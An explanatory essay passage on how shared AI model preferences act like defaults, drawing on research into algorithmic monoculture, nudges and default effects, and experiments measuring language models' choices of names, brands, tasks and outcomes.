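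A researcher therefore has to decide in advance which causes of agreement don't count as monoculture, and has to include a varied set of models. With the 72 models, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the agreement came from difficulty or from similar training. In the larger, more varied collection, the models formed clusters that matched their developers and model families better than their subject skills. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some monoculture.

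This dispute affects how to read the earlier estimate that nine language-model judges were worth about two independent ones. Part of the overlap in their errors may come from sentences that would confuse any judge. The variance formula gives the same answer either way, because errors that coincide don't cancel out, whatever their cause. But the cause matters for reducing the overlap, since adding models with different training would help with errors that come from shared training and do little about those that come from confusing sentences.

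The result also depends on which features researchers compare. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. One measure compared the programs' text, and another was designed to capture their purpose and method. After ChatGPT's release, the text of programs in the same contest became more alike, but Burtch found no significant change in how similar their approaches were. The text converged most in variable names and in routine commands for loading and plotting data, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not converge.

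Burtch suggests that contestants tell an assistant which method to use and leave the routine details to it, so only the details converge. This fits the idea that an assistant's weak preferences affect the choices that instructions leave open. The evidence that approaches stayed diverse is weaker than the evidence that the text converged. Textual distance changed by an estimated −0.0017 per month, which is within the 95% confidence interval for approach (−0.0021 to 0.0006), so approaches could have converged just as fast. Kaggle also rewards contestants for beating one another, which gives them an incentive to differ that many programmers at work lack.

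The clearest change was in the choice of seed, the fixed value from which programs that use random numbers often start so that their results can be repeated. Programmers generally treat the value as unimportant, and many choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Burtch estimates that when ChatGPT appeared, about 42% of the Kaggle programs that set a seed used 42, and that this share had been growing by 0.3 percentage points a month. It then grew by about 1.2 points a month and reached 91.9% in May 2026. Programs whose comments looked written by AI were also more likely to use 42, even when Burtch compared submissions by the same contestant. Almost all contestants are nearly indifferent to the seed, so we would expect this result from the argument about weak leans.

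### Shift versus convergence

The seeds moved toward one value and also became more alike. A *shift* is a change in how many people choose an option, or in their average choice. *Convergence* is an increase in how similar their choices are. A uniform lean produces a shift, but whether it also produces convergence depends on where people started.

One way to measure similarity is the chance that two people picked at random made the same choice. If a share p chooses A and the rest choose B, that chance is p² + (1 − p)². The table shows three shifts toward A.

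| Share choosing A, before and after | Chance that two people match, before and after |
|---|---|
| 30% → 50% | 58% → 50% |
| 45% → 55% | 50.5% → 50.5% |
| 70% → 90% | 58% → 82% |

In the first row, a lean toward the less popular product makes choices more varied. In the second, a tenth of the population changes its choice, but the similarity of choices does not change. Choices converge only in the third row, where the lean favours a product that was already ahead.

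Convergence can also happen without a shift in the average. Suppose households set their heating anywhere from 16 to 24 degrees, with an average of 20, and then all ask the same assistant and set it to 20. The variety disappears, but the average stays the same. Similarly, when the three lenders replace independent decisions with a shared model, each still rejects 20% of applicants, so the total number of rejections is unchanged, but they now fall on the same people.

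Because of this difference, the homogenisation ratio can miss a uniform lean. If the three lenders still decide independently, but advice with the same lean leads each to reject 25% of applicants instead of 20%, the share rejected by all three rises from 0.8% to about 1.6%. The share expected from independent decisions at the new rates is also about 1.6%, so the ratio stays at 1. That expected share is calculated from the lenders' current rejection rates, which already include the effect of the lean.

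Evidence of homogenisation therefore can't establish that a lean has changed a total, and evidence that choices are still diverse can't rule it out.

The two effects can also occur together. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that correlated biases in language models make job applicants from some groups more likely than others to be rejected by every employer they apply to. A bias against a group raises its members' rejection rate at each employer, and the correlation concentrates those rejections on the same individuals. Earlier audits cited in the paper found conflicting directions of bias, with some showing that language models discriminated against women and others showing the reverse.

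### From screening people to choosing for them

Kleinberg and Raghavan's paradox depends on rivalry. Only one firm can hire the best candidate, so the second firm suffers when both use the same list. Most choices that people leave to an assistant don't involve this rivalry. Two programmers can both install PostgreSQL, and if it is the better database for them, an assistant that recommends it to both leaves both better off. The paradox applies only where people compete for the same thing or gain by being different, as when two companies ask for an original advertising slogan. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the problem in such cases, because people who use generative AI for their work have a reason to depart from what everyone else gets.

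In hiring, the fixed number of jobs limits how many people can be excluded, but many other choices have no such limit. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards. Every jury can honour the same actor, so juries that shared one ranking would probably leave more actors with nothing. The same applies to products, since no rule guarantees that a fixed number of database companies will find customers. When a programmer chooses a database, or leaves the choice to an AI assistant, the databases are the applicants. MongoDB, which was never Claude Code's first choice, resembles a job-seeker whom every employer has turned down.

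The results about accuracy apply only partly to AI preferences. Peng and Garg assume that some applicants are better than others and that firms are trying to find them, so independent errors cancel out and firms identify the better applicants. A request for a character's name has no correct answer. Many different advisers would still produce more varied names, but a reader might not consider them any better. Measurement is also a problem because, as with the counts for Claude Code alone, agreement among several models on PostgreSQL could reflect either its quality or their training data.

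Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of experimentation perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture, and it applies directly to products. In their model, people repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality, and each person picks whichever has the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, a few early disappointments can make everyone abandon the better option, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If people belong to separate groups with separate records, some group will probably keep using the better option. They proved that, over a long enough period, a shared record is more likely than separate records to leave society mistaken about which option is better. They add that even a small number of people who ignore the recommendation, or who like taking risks, can supply the missing evidence. The parallel with coding agents is loose,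 because an agent doesn't ordinarily learn from the databases it has installed for other people.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied whether several attempts are worth more than one when every decision-maker has learned from the same data. Some errors come from randomness in the training procedure, and retraining with new random numbers can remove them. Others come from the data. If a sample happens to contain nobody from a small group of qualified applicants, every model trained on it may reject that group, and only more data will help. Similarly, a user who repeats "add a database" in new conversations may get Supabase instead of PostgreSQL, but could ask a hundred times without getting MongoDB.

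## What research on defaults shows about influence without persuasion

A programmer who asks for a database and keeps whichever one the agent installs has accepted a default. Economists and psychologists have studied defaults for decades, mostly on forms and web pages. Defaults are part of *choice architecture*, the order, description and presetting of options, which affects what people choose. A pre-ticked box on a form gives no argument for its option, looks the same to everyone, and doesn't change in response to their answers. It would have the same effect whether an employer ticked it for a reason or somebody ticked it by accident. Research on defaults is therefore the best available evidence on whether a fixed arrangement can change how many people choose an option without adapting to any of them.

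### Automatic enrolment in a pension plan

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large American health-care and insurance company that changed its 401(k) plan, a retirement account into which employees pay part of their salary. Employees used to have to sign up, but from April 1998 the company enrolled all new employees unless they declined. By default, they contributed 3% of their salary to a money market fund, a cautious investment. The available contribution rates, the choice of funds and the company's matching rules stayed the same. The company also dropped the one-year wait to join, but this seems to have made almost no difference.

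After 3 to 15 months in the job, 37% of people hired in the year before automatic enrolment began were in the plan, compared with 86% of those hired in the year after. Participation also became more even between white and black employees, rising from 43% to 88% among white employees and from 22% to 81% among black employees.

The default also affected how much people contributed. Participants' average contribution fell from 7.4% of salary to 4.4%, partly because the plan now included many people who would otherwise have contributed nothing. But Madrian and Shea estimated that another 12% of the new employees would have joined anyway at a different rate, and contributed 3% because it was the default. If everyone earns the same, multiplying participation by the average contribution gives total saving of about 2.7% of salary before the change and 3.8% after it. That is a rise of about two-fifths,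 while participation more than doubled.

Sixty-one percent of the new employees contributed 3% of their salary to the money market fund, exactly as the company had preset. Only 1% of earlier employees had chosen that combination.

### Why people keep a default

Psychologists offer three main explanations for why defaults affect choices, and all three can apply at once. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) calls them ease, endorsement and endowment.

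Keeping a default is easier than changing it, and much of the effort of changing it can be in deciding what to choose instead. The pension plan had nine funds and allowed any contribution from 1% to 15%, so many employees may have put the decision off. Consistent with this, the share of automatically enrolled participants still at the full default fell from 92% to 57% over the first 15 months.

Endorsement means that people take the default as a recommendation. Madrian and Shea found evidence of this among employees hired before the change, who were never enrolled automatically. Those who joined the plan after the change were much more likely to use the money market fund, the default for new colleagues, than those who had joined earlier. They had to pick a fund themselves, so delay can't explain their choice. Madrian and Shea concluded that at least some of them had taken the default as investment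 advice.

Endowment means that people treat the default as something they already have. Psychologists have found that people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, so the default affects which option they prefer. An employee outside a retirement plan sees joining as a cut in take-home pay, whereas one already enrolled sees leaving as a loss of savings.

To compare the three explanations, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters score how strongly each was likely to apply to 58 sets of results. Defaults had larger effects where endorsement or endowment scored higher, but there was no detectable difference by ease score. The scores were rough judgements, and few of the studies had varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments vary that difficulty a great deal. For example, Chile first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards,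 and later required a notarised statement.

### Consent and organs donated

The best-known study of defaults, by the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein in 2003, is also about organ donation. They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be donors. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) reports that 82% agreed when being a donor was the default and 42% when not being a donor was the default. With no default, 79% agreed. Changing the answer took one click, so physical effort can hardly explain the 40-percentage-point difference between the two defaults.

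Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. In the four where people had to opt in, between 4% and 28% had agreed to donate organs. In the countries that presumed consent unless people opted out, the figure ranged from 86% to almost 100%. Persuasion had much less effect. The Netherlands, an opt-in country of 15.8 million people, sent more than 12 million letters asking citizens to register, and its consent rate did not change.

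The figures for opt-out countries count everyone who had not objected, including people who had never thought about it. They are also a poor guide to how many transplants take place. Johnson and Goldstein analysed actual donations from 1991 to 2001 and found that presumed consent was associated with an increase from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, or about 16%, after allowing for differences in hospitals, education and religion. In most countries the family makes the final decision, and hospitals need staff and equipment to use the organs in time. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), treats presumed consent as one factor among many and urges governments to invest in transplant services as well.

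The same gap could exist between a model's preference and its consequences. If an assistant recommends a charity, the user still has to give money and the charity still has to spend it well. There is no such gap when a coding agent installs a database, because the installation is the outcome database companies care about.

### How large the effects are

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out arrangements, covering 73,675 people, and found an average effect of 0.68, measured as Cohen's *d*. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and researchers often use it to compare studies that measured different things. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share choosing it by about 27 percentage points. The results varied widely. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46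 comparisons and no clear effect in ten, and in two they made people less likely to choose the option.

Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller ones on environmental choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that people may hold weaker preferences about products, which fits the earlier argument that near-indifferent users are the easiest to influence. Consistent with this, defaults had weak to non-existent effects in *Framing the Default*, an experiment on changing jobs and taking medication.

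A default is one kind of *nudge*, a change in how choices are presented that steers people without removing options or significantly changing their financial incentives. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined more than 200 studies of many kinds of nudges. The corrected estimate of their average effect size was 0.43. In the original version of the paper, defaults had an effect size of 0.62, and about 15% of all nudges seemed likely to backfire.

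Averages like these can be too high because of *publication bias*, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish striking results and leave out the rest. Suppose twenty teams each test a nudge that has no effect on a small group of people. At least one team will probably get an impressive result by chance. If only that team publishes, the nudge will appear to work.

Mertens and colleagues found signs of publication bias and acknowledged that the true effect was probably smaller than their estimate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, thought the problem was much more serious. When they adjusted for the bias by averaging several statistical models of how results go missing, the estimated effect of all nudges fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a decision, the category that includes defaults,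 it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43. The data fitted an average effect of zero in this category about as well as a positive one. The analysis gave no separate figure for defaults.

If we treat *d* as the size of the push, the simple model of choice from earlier gives a sense of what these numbers would mean.

| Estimate | *d* | Share of an evenly divided population that would switch |
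|---|---|---|
| Defaults (Jachimowicz and colleagues) | 0.68 | 25% |
| All nudges (Mertens and colleagues) | 0.43 | 17% |
| Structural nudges, corrected (Maier and colleagues) | 0.12 | 5% |
| All nudges, corrected (Maier and colleagues) | 0.04 | 2% |

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticises these corrections, noting that 91% of the observed effects were positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a bell curve. On this assumption, if the curve is centred near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire, and most of those failures must have gone unpublished. The data would also fit if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. Under the assumptions of Maier and colleagues' model, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26, though an average that leaves out every failure is bound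 to be positive. The criticism does show that particular nudges could have large effects even if the average is near zero, and Maier and colleagues accept that some may work. Szászi and colleagues, whose correction put the average for all nudges at about −0.01, warned against expecting large and consistent effects but made an exception for defaults.

Studying a complete set of trials is a more direct way to avoid publication bias. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, teams that test nudges for government. These 126 randomised trials covered 23 million people. In academic journals, the average nudge had raised the share of people doing what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points. In the nudge units' trials, the average rise was 1.4 points, an 8% increase on the starting level. DellaVigna and Linos attribute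 about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

These figures are for nudges in general, and defaults may well have larger effects. Even an effect of 1.4 percentage points across 23 million people would change about 320,000 decisions. The nudge units' result supports the argument that a weak lean can have a large total effect even when its effect on each person is small.

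### How the effect on saving shrinks

A default can have a large effect at first that mostly disappears later. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) re-examined automatic saving at nine companies that had introduced it between 2005 and 2011. Some companies enrolled new employees automatically, some raised new employees' contributions each year unless they objected, and some did both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after these changes with 55,937 hired in the year before.

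A projection from employees' first year, as early studies might have suggested, would have put the increase in saving at 2.6% of income. Following employees for longer and counting the money that stayed in their accounts showed an increase of 0.6% of income, which is 77% less.

Several things reduced the effect of automatic enrollment on savings. Employees who had to sign up for themselves did so later, or raised their contributions faster, and closed much of the gap with those enrolled automatically. Many people refused the automatic contribution increases. In a larger sample of 21 companies, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Some employees left their company before they had earned the right to keep its matching payments. When people changed jobs, they took out 42% of the money in their accounts as cash.

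The sample of companies was small, but Choi and colleagues cite a study of 46 other plans with a similar result. Among workers who stayed with their employer, automatic enrolment stopped adding to total contributions after the first year, because workers who had not been enrolled automatically were catching up.

Unlike the habituation and forgetting discussed earlier, catching up can shrink a default's effect even if the people who received the default don't change at all. The comparison group eventually makes the same choice without it. The same could happen with databases. If programmers who start with something else tend to move to PostgreSQL as their projects grow, an agent's preference for it affects when they adopt it more than whether they do. Measuring uptake on the day of installation would then overstate the lasting effect on market share. But the initial effect could also last,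 because moving an application to a new database is much more work than changing a pension contribution.

### Whether any arrangement is neutral

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that influence of this kind is unavoidable. They imagine the manager of a school cafeteria who learns that children take more of whatever food comes first. The manager could start with the healthiest food, start with the most profitable, or choose the order at random, but any order will affect what the children eat. They conclude that it makes little sense to object to choice architecture as such, and that the manager may as well choose the order that leaves the children better off, provided they can still take anything they like.

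Madrian and Shea describe a real example from car insurance. New Jersey and Pennsylvania both began to offer drivers a cheaper policy with a limited right to sue. New Jersey drivers got the limited policy unless they asked for full rights, while Pennsylvania drivers got full rights unless they gave them up. About 20% of policies in New Jersey included full rights, compared with 75% in Pennsylvania. Both legislatures had to decide what would happen to drivers who did nothing.

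A default can still do harm, and its designer can still be responsible for it. The company that Madrian and Shea studied had to preset some contribution, but it could have chosen a rate other than 3%. After an employee's first year, it added 50 cents for each dollar the employee contributed, on contributions up to 6% of salary. Someone who earned $40,000 and stayed at 3% therefore received $600 a year from the company instead of the $1,200 available at 6%. Chicago Booth's *Savings in America* makes the same criticism and adds that many of these employees missed investments with better long-term returns. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes a later version of Madrian and Shea's paper, which mentions simulations in which people who stay at such a default may save less after a few years than under a plan that makes them choose. The company can be responsible for these effects without having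 intended them, because once it knows the figures, it is deciding to leave the default at 3%.

Designers can sometimes avoid presetting an option by requiring everyone to choose, but this also has drawbacks. When Virginia made people state whether they would donate their organs, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided. A coding agent could likewise ask the programmer which database she wants, but if it asked about every open detail, she would gain little by delegating the work.

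Requiring people to choose also provides a benchmark for measuring a default's influence. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, 79% of people agreed to donate when they had to choose, compared with 82% under the opt-out default and 42% under the opt-in default. The 3-point difference is small enough to be chance, but the opt-in default lowered agreement by 37 points. Even if no arrangement is neutral, some can be much less neutral than others. A similar test for a language model would compare what users end up with when the model picks for them with what similar users pick when they have to choose for themselves.

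### How a model's answer differs from a preset option

A model's pick is fully a default only when the user has delegated the task, because only then does the pick take effect if she does nothing. A user who just asks which laptop to buy still has to buy it herself. But the recommendation may work like a default while she shops, by giving her a starting point and saving her the search.

A printed form also presets the same option for everyone, whereas a model with a lean only favours one option more often, which reduces the effect on the total. Suppose that people who had to choose would split evenly between A and B, and that presetting either option raises its share by 13.5 points, so that the gap between presetting A and presetting B is the 27 points that Jachimowicz and colleagues found. If a model always preset A, A's share would be 63.5%. If it preset A for 60% of users and B for the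 other 40%, the effects would largely cancel out, and A's share would be 0.6 × 63.5 + 0.4 × 36.5 = 52.7%. Even with a strong default effect, this modest lean would shift the total by less than three points.

Unlike a pre-ticked box, a model usually gives reasons, so its influence is partly persuasion, and research on silent defaults covers only part of it. Reasons might weaken the effect, because the user can check them, and a poor one could alert her to a preference of the model's that she would otherwise have missed. But reasons can also make a default more effective. *Beyond Standard Defaults*, a study of shoppers, reports that defaults accompanied by reasons promote purchases of green products by reducing people's urge to resist. A model can produce a fluent reason for choosing almost any common database, so giving one is weak evidence that the choice was good.

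Users may also take the answer as expert advice. Employees at the company Madrian and Shea studied seem to have treated the default as a recommendation, though it came with none, so an assistant that says "I recommend PostgreSQL" could have a larger effect through endorsement. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. Someone who suspects an AI company of favouring its business partners might discount its assistant's recommendations in the same way. Experiments on AI advice test this more directly than studies of pension plans can.

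Questioning a model takes almost no effort. An employee who wanted to understand the money market fund had to find somebody to ask, whereas a programmer can type "why not MongoDB?" and get an answer in seconds. This should help users who already have a doubt, although a second opinion from the same model comes from the same weights as the first. It may do little for other users, since the default in the organ-donation experiment made a difference of 40 points even though people could change the answer with one click. Telling users about the influence may not help much either. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on emotion and self-control, reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether anyone tells them about the nudge.

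Finally, a model often doesn't list the alternatives to what it chose. The pension plan gave employees a list of funds, and a consent form makes it obvious that a person can say yes or no. A programmer who types "add a database" may see only the name of the one she got. She can ask for alternatives, and agents sometimes mention them unprompted, but if she has never heard of other databases, she has little reason to ask. Nearly everyone in the research on defaults could see what they were turning down, so its estimates of how much defaults affect choices may be too low for users who can't.

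## Which preferences models show, and how steady they are

Research on defaults shows how people respond to a fixed arrangement, but not whether language models provide one. Models do so only if they favour some options over others and favour the same ones for most users. These are the argument's first two premises, and researchers can test both without recruiting users because they need only the models' replies.

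### Turning choices into a scale

Researchers usually test a model's preferences with a *forced choice*, in which they describe two options and tell the model to pick one. Much of the current work follows *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), who tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which of two states of the world it would prefer and told it to reply only "A" or "B". Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers.

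Repeated questions show how often a model picks x over y. To turn these shares into a scale, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the model favours it, which varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ with standard deviation σ. On each occasion the model picks the outcome with the higher utility. The chance that it picks x is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

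where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A computer searches for the averages and standard deviations that best reproduce the observed shares. Suppose three outcomes have averages of 1, 0.5 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. The model should pick the top outcome over the middle one 64% of the time and over the bottom one 76% of the time.

If a model usually picked a parrot over a kayak, a kayak over a bicycle and a bicycle over a parrot, no set of utilities could reproduce its choices. A model that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a circle like this in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, such circles appeared in fewer than 1% of sets. Larger models also chose more decisively, and the researchers concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

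The questions were hypothetical, and the answers had no consequences. People often say they would choose one thing and then choose another, so models might do the same.

### What twenty models chose to work on

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten companies and made them carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model chose which of two questions to answer. The questions came from a set of 180 real ones from Quora and 20 that the researchers had created with a language model. In another experiment, each model chose between two pieces of professional work from GDPval, a collection of tasks from 44 occupations, and then started on the one it picked.

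They reported the results as Elo scores, the scale that chess players use. A gap between two scores corresponds to a chance of winning:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A gap of 70 points means the model picks the higher-scoring option about 60% of the time, and a gap of 600 points means 97%. The fitted scores account for any tendency to pick the first option.

The gap between a model's most and least favoured kinds of question was typically more than 600 points. Nearly all the models most favoured the 20 created questions, which called for the sort of abstract reflection that models produce when told to write anything they like. Questions asking for an explanation of a concept or help with a fault came next. All 20 models tended to avoid questions asking for an ethical judgement or a product recommendation. The median correlation between two models' rankings of the ten kinds of question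 was 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Models agreed less about professional work. Most favoured scientific and technical tasks over tasks in real estate, retail and finance, but the correlations between models' rankings were around 0.5 to 0.6, and a few pairs of rankings were almost unrelated.

More capable models had stronger preferences. Wang and colleagues measured strength as the average distance between a model's fitted chance of picking an option and 50%. Its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for professional tasks. With only 20 models, the true correlation for questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. More capable models also had fewer circular preferences about questions. For professional tasks, there was no reliable trend once the researchers left out models that strongly favoured options in one position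 on the page.

If the trend in strength is real and extends to other choices, weak preferences may become stronger as companies replace their models. But these experiments measured which task a model chooses, and users rarely give it that choice. Someone who asks for a laptop recommendation will get one, even if the model would have picked a question about philosophy. The high correlations are more useful as evidence that models from different companies can end up with similar preferences, including some that nobody seems to have trained on purpose. Wang and colleagues could not trace where these preferences came from because they had no access to versions of the models from before the final stages of training.

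### Choices that users leave open

Choosing a name is closer to the kind of decision users delegate. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models from four developers to choose from pairs of common first names, pairs of numbers below 1,000 and pairs of invented city names. They presented each pair in both orders and with 50 differently worded questions, making 20,000 comparisons for each kind of item.

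All five models favoured names that were more common among babies born in 2020, picking them 65% to 75% of the time. When the researchers ranked the names at random three times and used those rankings to decide every pair, the more common name won 47% to 51% of the time. Models from several companies therefore share a real but modest preference for these names. The models also picked the higher of two numbers 70% to 79% of the time.

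Models' preferences also depend on wording. Blumer and colleagues found that changes a person would consider trivial could make some preferences appear or disappear, usually for no obvious reason. The order of the options also affected some models more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first of two names 82% of the time, while the other four models did so 51% to 57% of the time.

Small disturbances, such as a change of wording, affect a model's choice most when it is close to indifferent. This is because the model picks each token by scoring every candidate. With two options, the odds of picking the higher-scoring one are e^(gap/T), where the gap is the difference in scores and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 0.4 gives option A a 60% chance. A change of wording that adds 0.5 to the gap raises A's chance to 71%,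 while one that subtracts 0.5 lowers it to 48% and reverses the preference. If the gap is 3, A starts at 95%, and the same changes move it only to 97% or 92%.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments that differed in risk and average return. Every model was averse to risk, but to different degrees, so the same request would lead to different investments depending on whose model the customer used. Reordering the options or adding a clearly worse third one often changed how strongly a model favoured an investment, but seldom changed which one it favoured unless the two were nearly tied.

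A model's average choice can be steady even if its individual choices change with the wording of the request. Suppose half of all users word their requests in a way that adds 0.5 to a gap of 0.4, and half in a way that subtracts 0.5. The model then picks A in 59% of conversations, compared with 60% if wording had no effect. Wording therefore has little effect on the total if it varies at random between users. It matters more if users share the same wording, as they do when a company puts it in the system prompt.

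The brands that models recommend vary surprisingly little with the kind of person asking. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ChoiceEval, a test with 2,070 questions on ten topics. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the questions to suit nine types of user, such as people on a budget and people concerned about the environment. In March 2025 the researchers put the questions to GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and extracted up to five recommendations from each reply. On average across the topics, each model's most common recommendation for a topic appeared in 70% to 76% of its replies. All three models included Tesla in about nine out of ten replies about electric cars.

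The recommendations also favoured American companies. The table shows how many times as often American brands appeared as brands from another region.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes, US and Europe | 4.4 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Hotel chains, US and Europe | 3.2 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Electric cars, US and Asia | 2.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 |

DeepSeek also favored American brands despite coming from a Chinese company, but its preference was usually weaker. The clearest exception was weekend trips. DeepSeek recommended European cities more often than American ones, while Gemini's ten most frequent suggestions were all in the United States.

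Rienecker and colleagues compared some of these results with the world market. The ten best-selling makers of running shoes include four American, three European and three Asian companies, and the Chinese company BYD sells more electric cars than anyone else. The models therefore favor American brands in these markets more than sales would predict. Other comparisons are less persuasive. American laptops appeared about 140 times as often as European ones in GPT-4o's replies, but few large laptop makers are European. The researchers also compared the weekend trips the models suggested with the cities that attract the most international visitors, but people usually take weekend trips close to home.

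A larger problem is that users' purchases don't match the world average. All the questions were in English, and a person who asks about running shoes in English may well live in the United States and buy American brands anyway. The study gives good evidence of a lean that holds across many types of user, but much weaker evidence about uptake, which depends on what those users would have bought without the advice.

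### The same model on a different task

ChoiceEval varied the user but always asked for a recommendation. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the *deployment context*, the task in which a model makes a choice. Five models made 1.2 million choices, some while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and others in a neutral condition where they received only the question.

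In their first experiment, models compared 15 countries on traits such as which had better "vibes" and which had a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts, and they found a significant difference in 37% of tests. To see whether other changes would have the same effect, they ran further tests on Llama-3.3-70B. For this model, changing the context also made a significant difference in 37% of tests, while rewording the question did so in 10% and changing the temperature in 5%, about what chance alone would produce.

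The second experiment repeated part of Mazeika and colleagues' study with 50 outcomes. The broad order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Saving lives stayed above receiving money, which stayed above going into debt. But about 61% of outcomes moved significantly up or down the ranking between at least two contexts. Outcomes involving human lives and animal welfare were among the least stable.

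Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, which measure how much a model values one outcome relative to another. If preventing a death has a utility of 4 and receiving a million dollars has a utility of 2, the exchange rate is 2. They calculated this rate for every pair of outcomes in each of the five contexts. For the median pair, the highest rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The figure was 1.69 for the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

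The factor of 2.47 probably overstates how much a typical change of task matters. It compares the highest of five estimates with the lowest, and those would differ somewhat through measurement error even if the task had no effect. The typical change between two contexts, again for the median pair, was a factor of 1.55. The ratios also depend on which outcome is assigned a utility of zero. The formula for choices uses only differences between utilities, so the scale has no natural zero, and the researchers set "no change" to zero in every context. When an outcome's utility is close to zero, a small measurement error can produce a very large ratio. Changes in ranking don't depend on the choice of zero, so they are better evidence that context matters.

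A lean can be uniform within each kind of task but differ between kinds, as with different kinds of database project, so these results do not mean that leans cancel out. The effects of context were also similar across companies. All five models ranked poorer countries higher when writing video scripts than they did on average, and ranked richer countries higher in the neutral condition. Most earlier studies used only the neutral condition, so they may have measured a lean that few users encounter.

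The overall lean depends on how common each task is. Suppose users would split evenly between A and B without the model, and the model picks A in 60% of school essays and 45% of Reddit posts. If 80% of these requests are for essays, the model picks A 57% of the time overall. If only 20% are for essays, it picks A 48% of the time. The overall lean can therefore change direction when people start using the model for different work, even though the model has not changed.

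Instructions about the character a model should play can have an even larger effect on its preferences. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had models choose between tasks, first as the usual helpful assistant and then in other roles. In an "evil" role, the model's preferences had a slight negative correlation with the assistant's (−0.15). Yet a pattern of internal activity linked to the assistant's preferences also helped predict the model's choices in the other roles. In one model, strengthening or weakening this pattern moved how often it picked a given task between about 1% and about 99%. People who use an ordinary chatbot mostly get the default character, so they encounter the same preferences. A business that builds a product on the same model may give it a different character, and its customers may then encounter different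 preferences.

### When a preference reaches the output

A forced-choice test makes the model compare two options and report the result. Most work doesn't require that comparison, so a preference that is clear in a test might never affect anything a user sees.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by offering models outcomes they had ranked highly. They first fitted a utility scale for each of seven models, and the scales predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving people from a disease, if the model's work won. Half of the prompts offered an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and half from the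 bottom third. Other models judged the work in pairs without knowing which outcome was at stake.

Work written for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work written after an instruction to try hard won 76.8%, so the judges could detect differences in quality. Telling a model that it was a "world-class" writer or translator, instead of a "skilled" one, raised its share of wins to 61.2%. The prospect of funding something harmful lowered the quality of the work. The researchers concluded that coherent preferences in a forced choice don't show that a model has desires that motivate it.

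*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to predict how they would play the final round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

However, the argument about shared influence does not depend on models being motivated. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a preference affects how well a model does a job someone else has specified. But when a programmer types "add a database", the preference affects which database the model picks, and installing PostgreSQL takes no more effort than installing another one.

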